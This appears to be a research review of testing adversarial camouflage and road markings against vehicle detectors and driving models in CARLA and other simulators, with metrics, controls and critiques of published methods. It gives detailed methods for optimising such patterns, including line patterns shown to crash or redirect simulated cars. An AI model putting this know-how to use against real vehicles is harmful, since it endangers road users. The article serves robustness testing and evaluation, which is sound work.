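# Testing Adversarial Objects in Simulators: CARLA, Unreal Engine, Unity and Blender

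## What an adversarial object is and what a simulator replaces

An adversarial object is a physical or simulated object whose surface or shape someone has designed to make a vision model fail. In the usual example, researchers compute a pattern of coloured blotches and cover a car's doors, bonnet and roof with it. A person sees a car with odd paintwork, but an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in an image, may not detect the car. If another vehicle relies on that detector to brake, engineers will want to know how often it fails, from which directions and in what light. Since 2018 researchers have tested this in simulators, which draw the car, the road and the weather as images for the detector to process.

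Research on adversarial objects grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are digital images with slight changes to their pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which the attacker starts from an image x₀ and looks for an altered image x̃ that misleads the model while the size of the change, ‖x̃ − x₀‖, stays within a small limit ε. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this digital attacker, who can edit the model's input directly, from a physical attacker, who controls only what is in front of the lens. The small limit is of little use for physical attacks because a camera has to be able to record the pattern, as *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out. Physical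 patterns are therefore much stronger than digital ones, and people can usually see them.

A patch is a flat adversarial pattern attached to part of an object or scene, such as a printed sheet on a car door. Camouflage is an adversarial texture that covers most or all of a three-dimensional object, although Wei and colleagues classify most vehicle camouflage as "sticker". A patch on a car's left door can't be seen from the right, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* that the camera angle limits flat attacks in general. Camouflage has to work from every side, so a fair test of it needs camera views all around the object.

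### Scoring a detector's mistakes

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class label such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide whether a box is correct, a tester compares it with the car's true box using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box measures 200 by 100 pixels and the detected box is the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right, the two share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many tests accept an IoU of 0.5 or more and would count this box as correct, but a test with a threshold of 0.75 would count it as an error.

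Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cars it found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two over all confidence levels. To calculate the simplest form of AP, a tester goes down the list from the most confident box to the least, notes the precision so far at each correct box, adds up those values and divides by the number of real cars. A car the detector missed adds zero. When a test has several object classes, the mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of their AP scores.

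In this made-up test, each of five images contains one car. The tester renders each image three times, with the car in ordinary paint, a random pattern and an adversarial pattern. The random and adversarial rows contain only cars that the detector also found in ordinary paint.

| Surface | Boxes by confidence (✓ correct, ✗ wrong) | Recall | AP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.95 ✓, 0.90 ✓, 0.80 ✗, 0.70 ✓, 0.60 ✓, 0.30 ✗ | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | – |
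| Random pattern | 0.80 ✗, 0.75 ✓, 0.65 ✓, 0.45 ✓, 0.30 ✗ | 3 of 5 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.80 ✗, 0.55 ✓, 0.40 ✓, 0.30 ✗ | 2 of 5 | 0.23 | 50% |

With ordinary paint, the precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8. The sum is 3.55, and dividing by five cars gives an AP of 0.71. (Many benchmarks smooth the precision curve first, which would make it 0.72.)

The last column is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack works. Wei and colleagues count only the objects that the detector found before the attack: ASR = 1 − (objects still found under attack ÷ objects found without it). Here that is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. A tester who divides by all five cars gets 60%, because the car that the detector missed before the attack also counts as a success. A tester who keeps Wei's formula but discards boxes with a confidence below 0.5 loses one more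 car under attack and gets 75%. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its formula and confidence threshold.

The first two rows of the table are the controls. The benign control is the same scene rendered with the object's ordinary surface. It shows which failures would have happened anyway, such as the one on the fifth car, which might be far away or half hidden by a wall. The random-texture control is the same scene with an unoptimised pattern, and it shows how much of the failure any odd surface would cause. Detectors learn from photographs of cars in ordinary colours, so a car with a bright random pattern may well confuse them a little.

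A test needs both the benign control and the random control. With only the benign control, the attack in the table seems to lower AP from 0.71 to 0.23, but the random pattern alone lowers it to 0.38, so about two thirds of the drop needed no optimisation. A tester with only the random control would see AP drop from 0.38 to 0.23 and would not know that the detector handles the normal car well. Testing several random patterns with colours and contrast close to the adversarial one also helps, since a single pattern may happen to be easy or hard for the detector.

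### Why photographs taken by hand compare badly

On a real road, each of these controls requires repainting or rewrapping a car. In the procedure Jiang and colleagues describe, the team closes the road, changes the vehicle's surface with coatings or stickers, and collects images while weather, light, distance and angle vary. They add that nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions afterwards.

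That is a problem for the comparison, and more care by the photographer only partly solves it. Suppose the crew photographs the ordinary car at ten in the morning and needs two hours to apply the camouflage. By noon the sun has moved, so the shadows on the bodywork have shifted and a bright reflection has left the windscreen. The tripod stands a few centimetres from where it was. Other cars have parked in the background, which matters because detectors also use an object's surroundings to make their predictions, as Wei and colleagues explain. If the detector now misses the car, the cause may be the pattern, the light or the background.

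The amount of work also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Testers call the set of all combinations of conditions the factor grid. A modest grid could have eight azimuths (the camera's horizontal angle around the car), three elevations (its vertical angle), three distances and four kinds of weather. That makes 288 photographs for one surface, or 864 for the ordinary, random and adversarial surfaces. The crew also has to wait for the right weather, such as fog, to take some of them.

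In a simulator, a program called a capture script works through the grid. For each combination, it sets the scene, places the object and the camera, renders an image and saves it with its labels. It changes only the car's surface between the benign image and the adversarial one. The car, paint, road, sun and camera are all synthetic, but the detector is the same one that would process real photographs. Its mistakes on rendered images may differ from its mistakes on real ones. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and its size is a separate question.

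### What a rendering engine computes

A rendering engine turns a description of a scene into an image. The description has four parts. The geometry is a mesh of small polygons that gives each object its shape. Materials define how each surface reflects light, including its colour and how rough or metallic it is. Lights have a position or direction, a colour and a strength. The camera has a position, a direction, a field of view and a resolution. For every pixel, the engine calculates which surface the camera would see there and how much light of each colour would reach the camera from that surface.

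The colour usually comes from a texture map (or UV map), the flat image that a renderer wraps around a 3D model. Each point on the mesh has coordinates, u and v, that give its position in the image. To camouflage a simulated car, a tester replaces this one image file. The engine then bends the pattern around the wheel arches, darkens it in the shade and washes it out under glare. When a tester pastes a pattern onto a finished picture instead, someone has to add these effects by hand.

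A real-time engine has only a few hundredths of a second to render each image, so it approximates much of how light behaves, especially light that bounces from one surface to another. A path tracer follows many random light paths for each pixel and averages them. This takes seconds or minutes per image, but the result is usually closer to how light behaves. Bounced light can matter for an adversarial pattern on a car because a red wall beside the car tints the colours that reach the camera.

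Rendering also helps to make the pattern. A pattern optimised for a single photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. The common remedy is expectation over transformation, which Wei and colleagues trace to Athalye and his co-authors. The optimiser applies the pattern under many random angles, distances and brightness levels, measures how well the model does, and adjusts the pattern to worsen the model's average performance. Athalye's team used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many angles. The method makes the pattern robust only over the range of views sampled, so a test should include some views outside that range. Adjusting the pattern is easiest with a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each change to the texture changes the image. Jiang and colleagues added a separate renderer of this kind to their set-up because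 CARLA's did not provide these gradients.

### Unreal Engine, Unity, CARLA and Blender

Unreal Engine, from Epic Games, and Unity, from Unity Technologies, are real-time game engines. They supply the renderer, the physics and an editor for building scenes. Unity users write scripts in C#, and Unreal users work in C++ or a visual scripting system called Blueprint. Neither engine comes with a city, traffic or ready-made labels for a detection test. A team that uses either one directly has full control over the scene but must build much of the test itself.

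CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal. It adds to the engine towns with road maps, vehicles, pedestrians, and cameras that a Python script can attach to a vehicle. One of its cameras records which object each pixel belongs to, so nobody has to label the true bounding boxes by hand. A script sets the weather through numeric parameters, including the sun's altitude and azimuth, cloudiness, rain, fog density and wetness. Jiang and colleagues also mention AirSim, another Unreal-based simulator that focuses more on drones, and LGSVL, which runs on Unity. They find that adversarial research has concentrated on CARLA.

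Blender is free modelling software that artists use to build meshes and lay out their texture maps, and many objects in game engines start there. It has an offline path tracer, Cycles, and a faster real-time renderer, and Python scripts can control both. It suits tests that need careful lighting of one object. It has no traffic or driving model, so it is a poor fit for tests in which a vehicle has to react to what its camera records.

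Blender 4.5 came out in July 2025 as a long-term-support version with two years of fixes. Unity 6 came out in October 2024. Unreal changes quickly. In version 5.7, Epic Games moved MegaLights, a system for scenes with many lights, into beta, and CARLA now describes its newer line as running on Unreal 5.8. The same car can look different in images rendered after an engine update, so a published test should state the exact version.

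The version matters even more with CARLA, because the project maintains two release lines. The older one runs on Unreal 4.26, from 2020. CARLA's *Downloads* lists 0.9.16 as the newest release on that line, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced it in September 2025. This release can export scenes to a format that other programs read, so a tester could render the same car in a second engine. It also connects to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles CARLA video from a text prompt. Restyling is useful for training data but risky for adversarial tests, because the model repaints the whole picture and may alter the adversarial pattern.

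*CARLA teams up with Neya Systems to upgrade to Unreal Engine 5* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the plan for the newer line in March 2024. Neya's parent company pushed for the upgrade because it needed a virtual testbed for a US defence research competition on medical triage. Version 0.10.0 followed that December on Unreal 5.5, with finer geometry and more realistic bounced light. It was a step back for adversarial tests in several ways, which *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) describes. The weather was fixed at daylight, so a script could not move the sun or add cloud, rain or fog. Town 10 was the only numbered town left, though an open-cast mine was added. Most vehicles were gone, the tool for importing new objects did not work, and scripts could change textures only on objects with a blueprint, Unreal's template for a scripted object. The team expected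 both lines to coexist for the foreseeable future.

In CARLA's newer Unreal 5 version, the source code in *Weather.h* (2026) applies a script's weather settings to the sun, fog and clouds. According to a comment in the code, without this step the sky stays as the map's author saved it, whatever weather the script sets. A tester could then label clear-day images "fog" and conclude that fog makes no difference. CARLA offers nightly builds of this version, but they contain experimental changes, according to CARLA's *Download*. For a test that varies the weather, 0.9.16 is the safer choice in 2026. Anyone who needs the newer renderer should check sample images from every condition before trusting the labels.

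The developers' comments in CARLA's *Weather.cpp* (2026) also show how much simulated light depends on developers' choices. In the sky set-up they inherited, sunlight fell from 100,000 lux with the sun one degree above the horizon to 5 lux with it half a degree below, so dusk was abrupt. An earlier moon setting of 200 lux made a moonlit street ten times brighter than one under street lamps; a real full moon gives 0.1 to 0.3 lux. The strength of bounced sunlight differed from map to map and flattened the shadows. The new code corrects much of this, so "sunset" in one build is a different condition from "sunset" in another. A benign control from an earlier build or another map is therefore not a valid comparison for camouflage tested in the current build.

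## 2018–2020: the first tests in game engines

Repainting a real car for every candidate pattern takes a lot of time and money, so Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) built their *CAMOU* test in Unreal Engine 4, according to Wei and colleagues. The engine let Zhang's team choose the pattern and its resolution, the car model, the camera and the surroundings.

The shape of a car was another reason to use a 3D engine. Many earlier physical attacks targeted stop signs, which are flat. When a camera moves around a flat sign, a simple formula converts the old image into the new one, so an optimiser can compute how a pattern will look from any position. A car has curved panels, and some parts block others from view as the camera moves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *CCA*, argue that this calls for a full 3D simulation. They add that cars should be harder to hide from detectors than stop signs,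 because COCO, a photo collection used to train many detectors, has 43,867 cars in its training images and 1,983 stop signs.

Game engines brought a new difficulty, though. To improve a pattern by gradient, an optimiser has to know how the detector's score s changes with each colour value in the texture c. The texture affects the score only through the rendered image I, so the calculation has two factors:

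∂s/∂c = ∂s/∂I × ∂I/∂c

The detector is a neural network, so anyone who has its weights can calculate the first factor. The second has to come from the renderer, but Unreal Engine returns only a finished image. Estimating the gradient by changing one colour value at a time and rendering the scene again would take many images. Even a coarse texture of 16 × 16 coloured squares has 768 colour values (red, green and blue for each square), so with 100 camera views, a single step of the optimiser would take 76,800 images. The early studies therefore trained a second network to approximate the engine, or searched for patterns by trial and error.

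### A network that imitates the engine

CAMOU uses a clone network to imitate the renderer and the detector together. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the network takes the camouflage texture, the background scene and the vehicle as inputs and outputs a single predicted detection score. To get the true scores for training, the team renders camouflaged cars in the engine and runs the detector on the images.

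The method then trains the clone on all the textures scored so far. Next, it holds the clone fixed and uses gradients to change the texture so that the predicted score falls. This works because the clone is an ordinary neural network. The method runs the new texture through the engine to get its true score, adds it to the training set, and repeats the process. The true scores are needed because the clone is only reliable for textures similar to those it has trained on. Without them, the optimiser could settle on a texture that lowers the predicted score but has no effect on the detector.

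Zhang and colleagues tested the camouflage against Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3, two widely used detectors at the time. They report that it hid the car in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors. *ACTIVE* (2023) retested the method and measured YOLOv3's AP at 90.7 on the normal car, 70.0 with a random pattern and 59.2 with CAMOU's pattern. The random pattern alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the drop.

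Hu and colleagues criticize the clone network because the clone and the camouflage depend on each other while both are still changing, so the process can get stuck on a poor pattern. A clone that gives one score per input also can't reproduce the randomness that simulators add when they render. Yang Zhang and Hassan Foroosh worked on both CAMOU and CCA, so part of this criticism comes from the method's own inventors.

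### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) measured how attacks changed a vehicle's driving, which a detector score doesn't measure. They used a closed-loop test, in which the model's output drives the vehicle and so changes what the camera records next. They attacked two models that came with CARLA, both of which convert camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. One had learned from recordings of people driving in the simulator, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good driving.

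Boloor and colleagues used one or two black lines on the road as the adversarial pattern, because human drivers would take them for skid marks and ignore them. CARLA 0.8.2 could only place objects from its own library, so they changed its source code to add a flat canvas of 200 × 200 pixels. They laid the canvas over the road at selected places and had it load an image file from a web server while the simulation ran. A script could then change the pattern without rebuilding the simulator.

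The script moved a line across the canvas in steps, from position 0 to 200, and rotated it between 0 and 180 degrees. For pairs of parallel lines, it also varied the gap. The tests covered two maps, three kinds of weather (clear, rain and sunset) and three tasks (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn). For each run, the script added up the steering angles over the frames that showed the pattern. Positive angles meant steering to the right, so on a right turn a lower sum meant a stronger attack.

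Right turns were the easiest to attack. In one example, the imitation model's steering went from +0.58, a right turn, to −0.18, and the car crashed. Among 375 double-line patterns, the most effective were rotated between 90 and 115 degrees, and narrow gaps worked slightly better than wide ones. This sweep partly serves as a random control, because it shows that most black lines on the road did much less harm than the most effective ones.

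To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues traced the model's strongest internal activations back to the pixels that caused them. On the normal right turn, these pixels lay mostly along the double yellow line in the middle of the road. With the attack, they lay on the painted lines, and the pattern resembled that of an ordinary left turn, where the pixels along the kerb stood out and the steering was −0.24. The team suspects that the model responded to the lines as if they were a kerb. This explanation is plausible, but the team shows only one image for each case.

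The second paper made the search space bigger. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, no longer required the two lines to be parallel, which increased the grid from 1,440 patterns to 12,960. A run took 20 to 40 seconds, so the full grid would need three to six days for one driving task on a single simulator. (Boloor and colleagues themselves estimate 45 days.) They used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of any untried pattern δ, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

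EI(δ) = E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)]

Here f(δ) is the score the pattern would get and y_max is the best score so far. A pattern can rank high because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain. The team ran 400 random patterns to start the model off and then 600 that the method chose. In all three tasks, the method found more successful attacks than a grid or random search with the same number of runs.

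They also compared three quantities that the search could maximise. The table gives the percentage of the 600 chosen runs that ended in each kind of failure.

| Quantity maximised | Left turn: wrong lane | Straight: wrong lane | Right turn: wrong lane | Right turn: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4 | 76.2 | 40.2 | 24.0 |
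| Absolute difference from normal steering | 99.8 | 77.3 | 100 | 95.2 |

The sum of steering angles almost completely failed on the straight road. When the lines pushed the car to one side, the imitation model steered back, and the two movements cancelled out in the sum, which can't happen with absolute differences. A tester who had used only the sum, which seems the natural choice, would have concluded that the model was safe on straight roads.

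The 95.2% collision rate comes from 600 runs made after the search had learned which patterns cause collisions. Small variations on a few effective designs can make up most of those runs, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of lines painted on a right turn would make the car crash.

The team also tried to hijack the car, making it take a different turn from the one it had been told to take, without leaving its lane or hitting anything. They first ordered the car to take the attacker's route and recorded its steering, then restored the original order and searched for lines that would reproduce that steering. Hijacking the car was much harder than making it crash. At a three-way junction, the success rates for the six possible changes of route were 25.9% for right to straight, 23.7% for left to straight, about 14% for both straight to right and left to right, 1.4% for right to left and zero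 for straight to left.

Both driving models were trained in CARLA, and Boloor and colleagues did not test the lines on a real road. The results show that simple lines could make these two models crash in the simulator, but not how often they would make real vehicles crash.

### A T-shirt from the physical world

Most studies start with a simulated pattern and then test whether it works physically, but *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), from a group at Intel and Georgia Tech, started with a physical object. The group already had a printed T-shirt that made a detector label its wearer a bird. It came from ShapeShifter, their earlier attack on stop signs, which uses expectation over transformation. They had found that this work took many rounds of designing, printing and testing, and they hoped CARLA would shorten them.

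They put the T-shirt's pattern on a CARLA pedestrian. The detector again reported a bird, with 98% confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions and orientations. They then made a new pattern inside CARLA that covered the whole shirt. It worked from different positions and from farther away. In their example, the detector reported a bird with 94% confidence.

These percentages are the detector's confidence in single images. They don't measure how often the attack works, and the proposal gives no success rates. It also doesn't give the range of angles over which the printed shirt worked on a real person, so the narrow range in CARLA could come from the simulator, the way the pattern fitted the pedestrian model or the pattern itself. To find out which, someone would have to photograph the real shirt from the same camera positions.

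Cornelius and colleagues also used CARLA to try a defence. They gave an ordinary detector only the depth image, which records each point's distance but no colour. The detector still found a stop sign, though this too was a single example. Against this defence, an attacker would have to change the sign's shape as well as its surface.

### Searching with small patterns

Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, went back to hiding cars from a detector and did not use a clone network. Their attack needs only the detector's output on images from CARLA, not its weights or a differentiable renderer.

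To make such a search feasible, they reduced the number of choices. Their Enlarge-and-Repeat process starts with a small grid of coloured cells, enlarges the cells into blocks and repeats the result across the car. A camera can still record large blocks at distances where fine detail blurs. However, every part of the car gets the same tile, so the search can't put one design on the roof and another on the doors, even if that would work better. A second technique, Discrete Searching, looks for a good pattern among a discrete set of options, so it needs no gradient.

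Comparing Wu and colleagues' scores with CAMOU's doesn't show which method is better, because each team ran its own simulated test, and a car that is easy to detect in one scene may be hard to detect in another. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* raised the same problem in 2020, when the field had no common environment for testing physical attacks.

Hu and colleagues used a different kind of search. They also chose an unusual target, painting one car to try to make the detector miss the cars around it. This can work in principle because detectors also use an object's surroundings to recognize it.

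Their method is an evolution strategy. It starts with a 16 × 16 pattern c and creates λ random variants of it, ζ₁ to ζ_λ. The engine renders each variant from many viewpoints, and the detector scores the unpainted cars. In simplified form, the method estimates the gradient as:

gradient ≈ (1 / λσ²) × Σ sₖ(ζₖ − c)

Here sₖ is the score for variant k relative to the average of all the variants, and σ sets how far the variants spread from c. The estimate points towards variants with high scores, and the method moves c in the opposite direction. It doesn't need to calculate how the engine works. Random variation between renders does less damage here than with a clone, because the estimate averages over many samples, but each step needs many images.

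### What 360 views can show

Hu and colleagues modelled a real downtown area in Unreal Engine and placed a 2015 Toyota Camry at 36 locations along its roads. At each location they recorded images from 20 fixed camera orientations. They used 18 locations to train the pattern and the other 18 for testing, so the test set has 18 × 20 = 360 views per camouflage. Splitting by location was a good decision because a random split of the images would have put nearly identical views of the same street in both sets.

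As controls, they painted the Camry in six ordinary car colours and five random patterns, then averaged the scores within each group. The table shows the mean detection confidence for the unpainted cars as a percentage. FCOS is a third detector from this period.

| Detector | Training: random | Training: optimised | Test: ordinary colours | Test: random | Test: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
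| YOLOv3 | 55.02 | 51.35 | 57.10 | 54.06 | 53.25 |
| Mask R-CNN | 48.90 | 46.82 | 48.87 | 48.79 | 47.97 |
| FCOS | 34.08 | 33.02 | 34.02 | 33.77 | 33.60 |

The optimised pattern lowered YOLOv3's confidence by 3.7 points more than the random patterns did at the 18 training locations, but by only 0.8 points more at the new locations. Most of its advantage was therefore specific to the places where it had been trained. Comparing the pattern only with ordinary colours would have hidden this, because random patterns produced about four fifths of the 3.9-point drop from ordinary colours in the YOLOv3 test.

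Hu and colleagues also counted the share of images in which the best detected box had an IoU above 0.5. For YOLOv3 this fell from 61.77% with random patterns to 60.48% with the optimised one. In a set of 360 images, that is a difference of about five images. (The exact percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of images out of 360, so the scored set must have differed a little from the nominal one.)

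A difference of five images could easily be chance. If the 360 images were independent, a score near 60% would have a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. Comparing the same view under both patterns would be a more sensitive test, but Hu and colleagues report only the averages, so we can't tell how many images changed in each direction. Five images getting worse and none getting better would be weak evidence of an effect, and 15 getting worse with 10 getting better would be almost none.

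The 360 images aren't independent. The 20 views at each location share the same street and neighbouring cars, so one hard-to-detect car can lower the score in many of them. For some purposes, the effective sample size is closer to 18, the number of locations, than to 360. The random control is also uncertain, because five patterns give only a rough idea of how much random patterns differ. Their average wouldn't show whether one of them did as well as the optimised pattern.

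There are some signs of a real but small effect. The optimised pattern did better than the random average on all three detectors and all three of the paper's measures, although measures taken from the same images tend to be correlated. Hu and colleagues also reversed the goal and searched for patterns that would make the neighbouring cars easier to detect. On the test set, YOLOv3's confidence rose from 54.06% to 54.97%, and the other two detectors also improved slightly. Because the search moved the scores in both directions, the effect is probably not just noise.

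A test set of this size would be enough to detect a large effect, such as a camouflage that halved the detection rate at most locations. It can't reliably measure a difference of one point, and with only 18 images for each of the 20 orientations, it can't show which camera angles are the most dangerous. Hu and colleagues describe their patterns as effective over "a huge variety of object locations, camera poses, and lighting conditions", but testing one painted car model at 18 locations in one simulated downtown is not enough to support that.

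## 2021–2024: overlays and neural renderers

From 2021, several groups got around the missing gradient ∂I/∂c by dividing each image between two renderers. CARLA still drew the street, a differentiable renderer drew the car, and a script combined the two pictures. Both renderers had to use the same camera position, so the script saved the camera's distance and angles with each CARLA image. The script also needed a mask, an image of the same size that marks the car's pixels.

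*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) placed a car at 155 points in CARLA and took 100 images at each, varying the camera's direction, pitch and distance. It used 12,500 of these images to make its camouflage and the other 3,000 to test it. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reused the same images, so at least these two papers' scores come from the same scenes.

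### Combining the car with the street

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, write out the calculation step by step. They first split the CARLA image in two:

X_ref = I_in · (1 − M)

B = I_in · M

I_in is the CARLA image and M is the mask, which is 0 on the car and 1 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so X_ref is the car on a black background and B is the street with a black hole in the shape of the car. A differentiable renderer then draws the camouflaged car, and a sum fills the hole:

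X_ren = N(Msh, T_adv, Φ_cam, X_ref)

I_out = X_ren + B

N is the renderer, Msh is the car's mesh, T_adv is the texture map the optimiser changes, and Φ_cam is the camera's position and angle. X_ren is the car in its new texture. I_out is the composite that goes to the detector.

The background B doesn't depend on the texture, so ∂I_out/∂T_adv equals ∂X_ren/∂T_adv, which the renderer can calculate. One backward pass gives the gradient for every colour value in the texture.

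FCA's formula for the composite does the same job with the opposite mask, which is 1 on the car:

I_adv = m · O + (1 − m) · I

Here O is the newly drawn car and I is the CARLA image. CNCA, a later method from RAUCA's team, also sets the mask to 1 on the car. Anyone combining code from these projects should check the mask convention first, because with the wrong one the script keeps the old car and deletes the street.

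The outline of the car has to match too. Zhou and colleagues took exact masks from CARLA's segmentation camera. Wang, Jiang and colleagues used a separate segmentation network, which can get the outline wrong and leave a rim of the original paint. Because B comes from a picture of the original car, the road also keeps any colour that car reflected onto it, so a red camouflage would not tint the tarmac beside it.

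### Whether the scene's light reaches the car

DAS and FCA both used a neural renderer from 2018 that lights the car with its own light source. If the CARLA car stood in the shade of a building, the rendered car was still brightly lit, and fog covered the street but not the rendered car. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) add in *DTA* that the renderer in DAS couldn't draw a transparent windscreen.

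The two methods differ in how much of the car they cover and what they optimise. DAS painted the roof, bonnet and doors. It started from an ordinary picture, such as a smiley sticker, and changed it so that the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output no longer lay on the car. FCA covered the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights, and directly lowered the detector's scores for the car. YOLOv5 found the normal car in 92.1% of the 3,000 test images, the DAS car in 72.6% and the FCA car in 32.1%. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues extended DAS to the full body, YOLOv5 found the car in 60.5%. Covering more of the car therefore explains 12 points of FCA's 40-point lead, and the other changes explain the rest.

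To get the gradient while keeping CARLA's lighting, Suryanto and colleagues trained a network to predict how an image changes when the car's colour changes. They rendered a Toyota Camry at 75 places in CARLA, from eight directions and in 50 flat colours, for a total of 30,000 images. The network takes an image of the car in one colour as a reference, extracts four maps of how light and shadow fall on it, and uses them to predict how CARLA would render the car in a second flat colour. Training on flat colours avoids errors from wrapping a texture around the car. Once trained, the network can also shade patterns.

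The neural renderer still has to be given the pattern's position on the car. DTA repeats one small square pattern and tilts it to fit the camera angle, as if most of the car were flat, which is inaccurate on curved panels. *ACTIVE* replaced the tilt with triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern onto the car from three directions and uses the depth image to work out which way each part of the surface faces. The pattern then no longer depends on one car's texture map, so *ACTIVE* could optimise it on five car models together. It also trained the network on only nine colours, which took 82% less data, and the network reproduced 50 other colours almost as accurately as before.

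A repeated pattern has a drawback, according to Zhou and colleagues. The projection used to make the pattern doesn't exactly match the one Unreal uses to apply it, so the detector is tested on a slightly different camouflage from the one that was optimised. RAUCA therefore went back to the 2018 renderer, which follows the car's own texture map, and added a network that learns the light from CARLA. This network takes the picture of the car in white paint, X_ref, and produces two maps. In simplified form:

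X_ren = F₁ · X_nr + F₂

X_nr is the car as the older renderer draws it, F₁ scales each pixel, and F₂ adds to the result. Suppose a door panel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In deep shade, F₁ might be 0.3, which lowers the brightness to 0.24. Fog between the camera and the car adds light, so an F₂ of 0.2 raises the brightness to 0.44.

| Method | Texture | Light on the car while making the texture | Main simulated test |
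|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Roof, bonnet and doors | The renderer's own | Composites |
| FCA | Whole painted body | The renderer's own | Composites |
| DTA | Small pattern, repeated | Learned from CARLA | Rendered in CARLA |
| ACTIVE | Small pattern, projected from three directions | Learned from CARLA | Rendered in CARLA |
| RAUCA | Texture map of the car | Learned from CARLA in 16 kinds of weather | Rendered in CARLA |

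### Training in 16 kinds of weather

To train the network for light, Zhou and colleagues combined four sun heights with four fog densities. They rendered 69,120 images, showing the car in each combination at 30 places, from 16 camera positions and in nine colours. For the texture, they used 40,960 images, from 20 places and 128 camera positions in each combination. They and the CNCA paper both report 59,152 images for testing the network, but the factors listed in RAUCA's appendix multiply to 49,152.

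A distant car fills few pixels, so it contributes little to an error averaged over the whole image. The team therefore multiplied the error by h·w/s, where h and w are the image's height and width and s is the number of car pixels. With this weighting, the average difference from CARLA's own rendering at 20 metres was 5.23 instead of 6.76, apparently on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

They then tested whether the weather or the renderer made the difference. They made four textures and measured YOLOv3's AP on each, where lower means a stronger attack:

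| Images used to make the texture | Older renderer, with its own light | RAUCA's renderer |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's default weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Training on images with varied weather made the camouflage much stronger with RAUCA's renderer, but it didn't help with the older one and may have weakened the camouflage slightly. The older renderer doesn't apply the weather to the car. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a clear, bright car looks less realistic in a foggy street than in a clear one, so the optimiser learns from worse images.

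I would not read much into the rise from 0.60 to 0.64, though.

Changing the weight of the term that keeps the texture smooth moved RAUCA's AP from 0.30 to 0.34, so a difference of 0.04 can come from details of the optimisation. The gap between the two renderers is far larger. In the same paper's main test, an unoptimised random pattern scored 0.62, about the same as both textures from the older renderer.

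The 16 kinds of weather were also less varied than they seemed, because half were night scenes. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, point out that CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, as it was at two of their four sun angles, −90 and −30 degrees. They changed the angles to −90, 10, 45 and 90 degrees, shifted the camera positions at random, and made the car's surface look like a sticker instead of glossy paint, because they use stickers in physical tests. The new set has only 32,768 images.

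Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, aimed for a camouflage that people would find less odd. A text-to-image diffusion model generates the texture from a prompt such as "colorful camouflage". The optimiser adjusts a list of numbers that the model receives along with the prompt, rather than the pixels directly, and a limit on the size of those numbers keeps the image close to what the prompt describes. They used the same image counts as RAUCA to train the renderer and make the texture, and tested the texture on 8,192 images.

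| Surface | AP, YOLOv3 | Mean AP, six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | 0.779 |
| Random | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| DAS | 0.671 | 0.723 |
| FCA | 0.581 | 0.650 |
| DTA | 0.521 | 0.541 |
| ACTIVE | 0.473 | 0.504 |
| CNCA | 0.485 | 0.495 |

CNCA and ACTIVE perform almost equally well. The random pattern lowers mean AP by about a third as much as CNCA does. DAS does worse than the random pattern, probably in part because it leaves much of the car in ordinary paint. The table omits RAUCA, although the same four researchers wrote the RAUCA and CNCA papers. RAUCA had lowered YOLOv3's AP to 0.304 in a very similar test, so making CNCA look natural seems to have weakened the attack considerably. Forty-five people rated how natural the cars looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave CNCA 2.84, the other camouflages about 2 and the normal car 4.68.

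### Coloured placeholders

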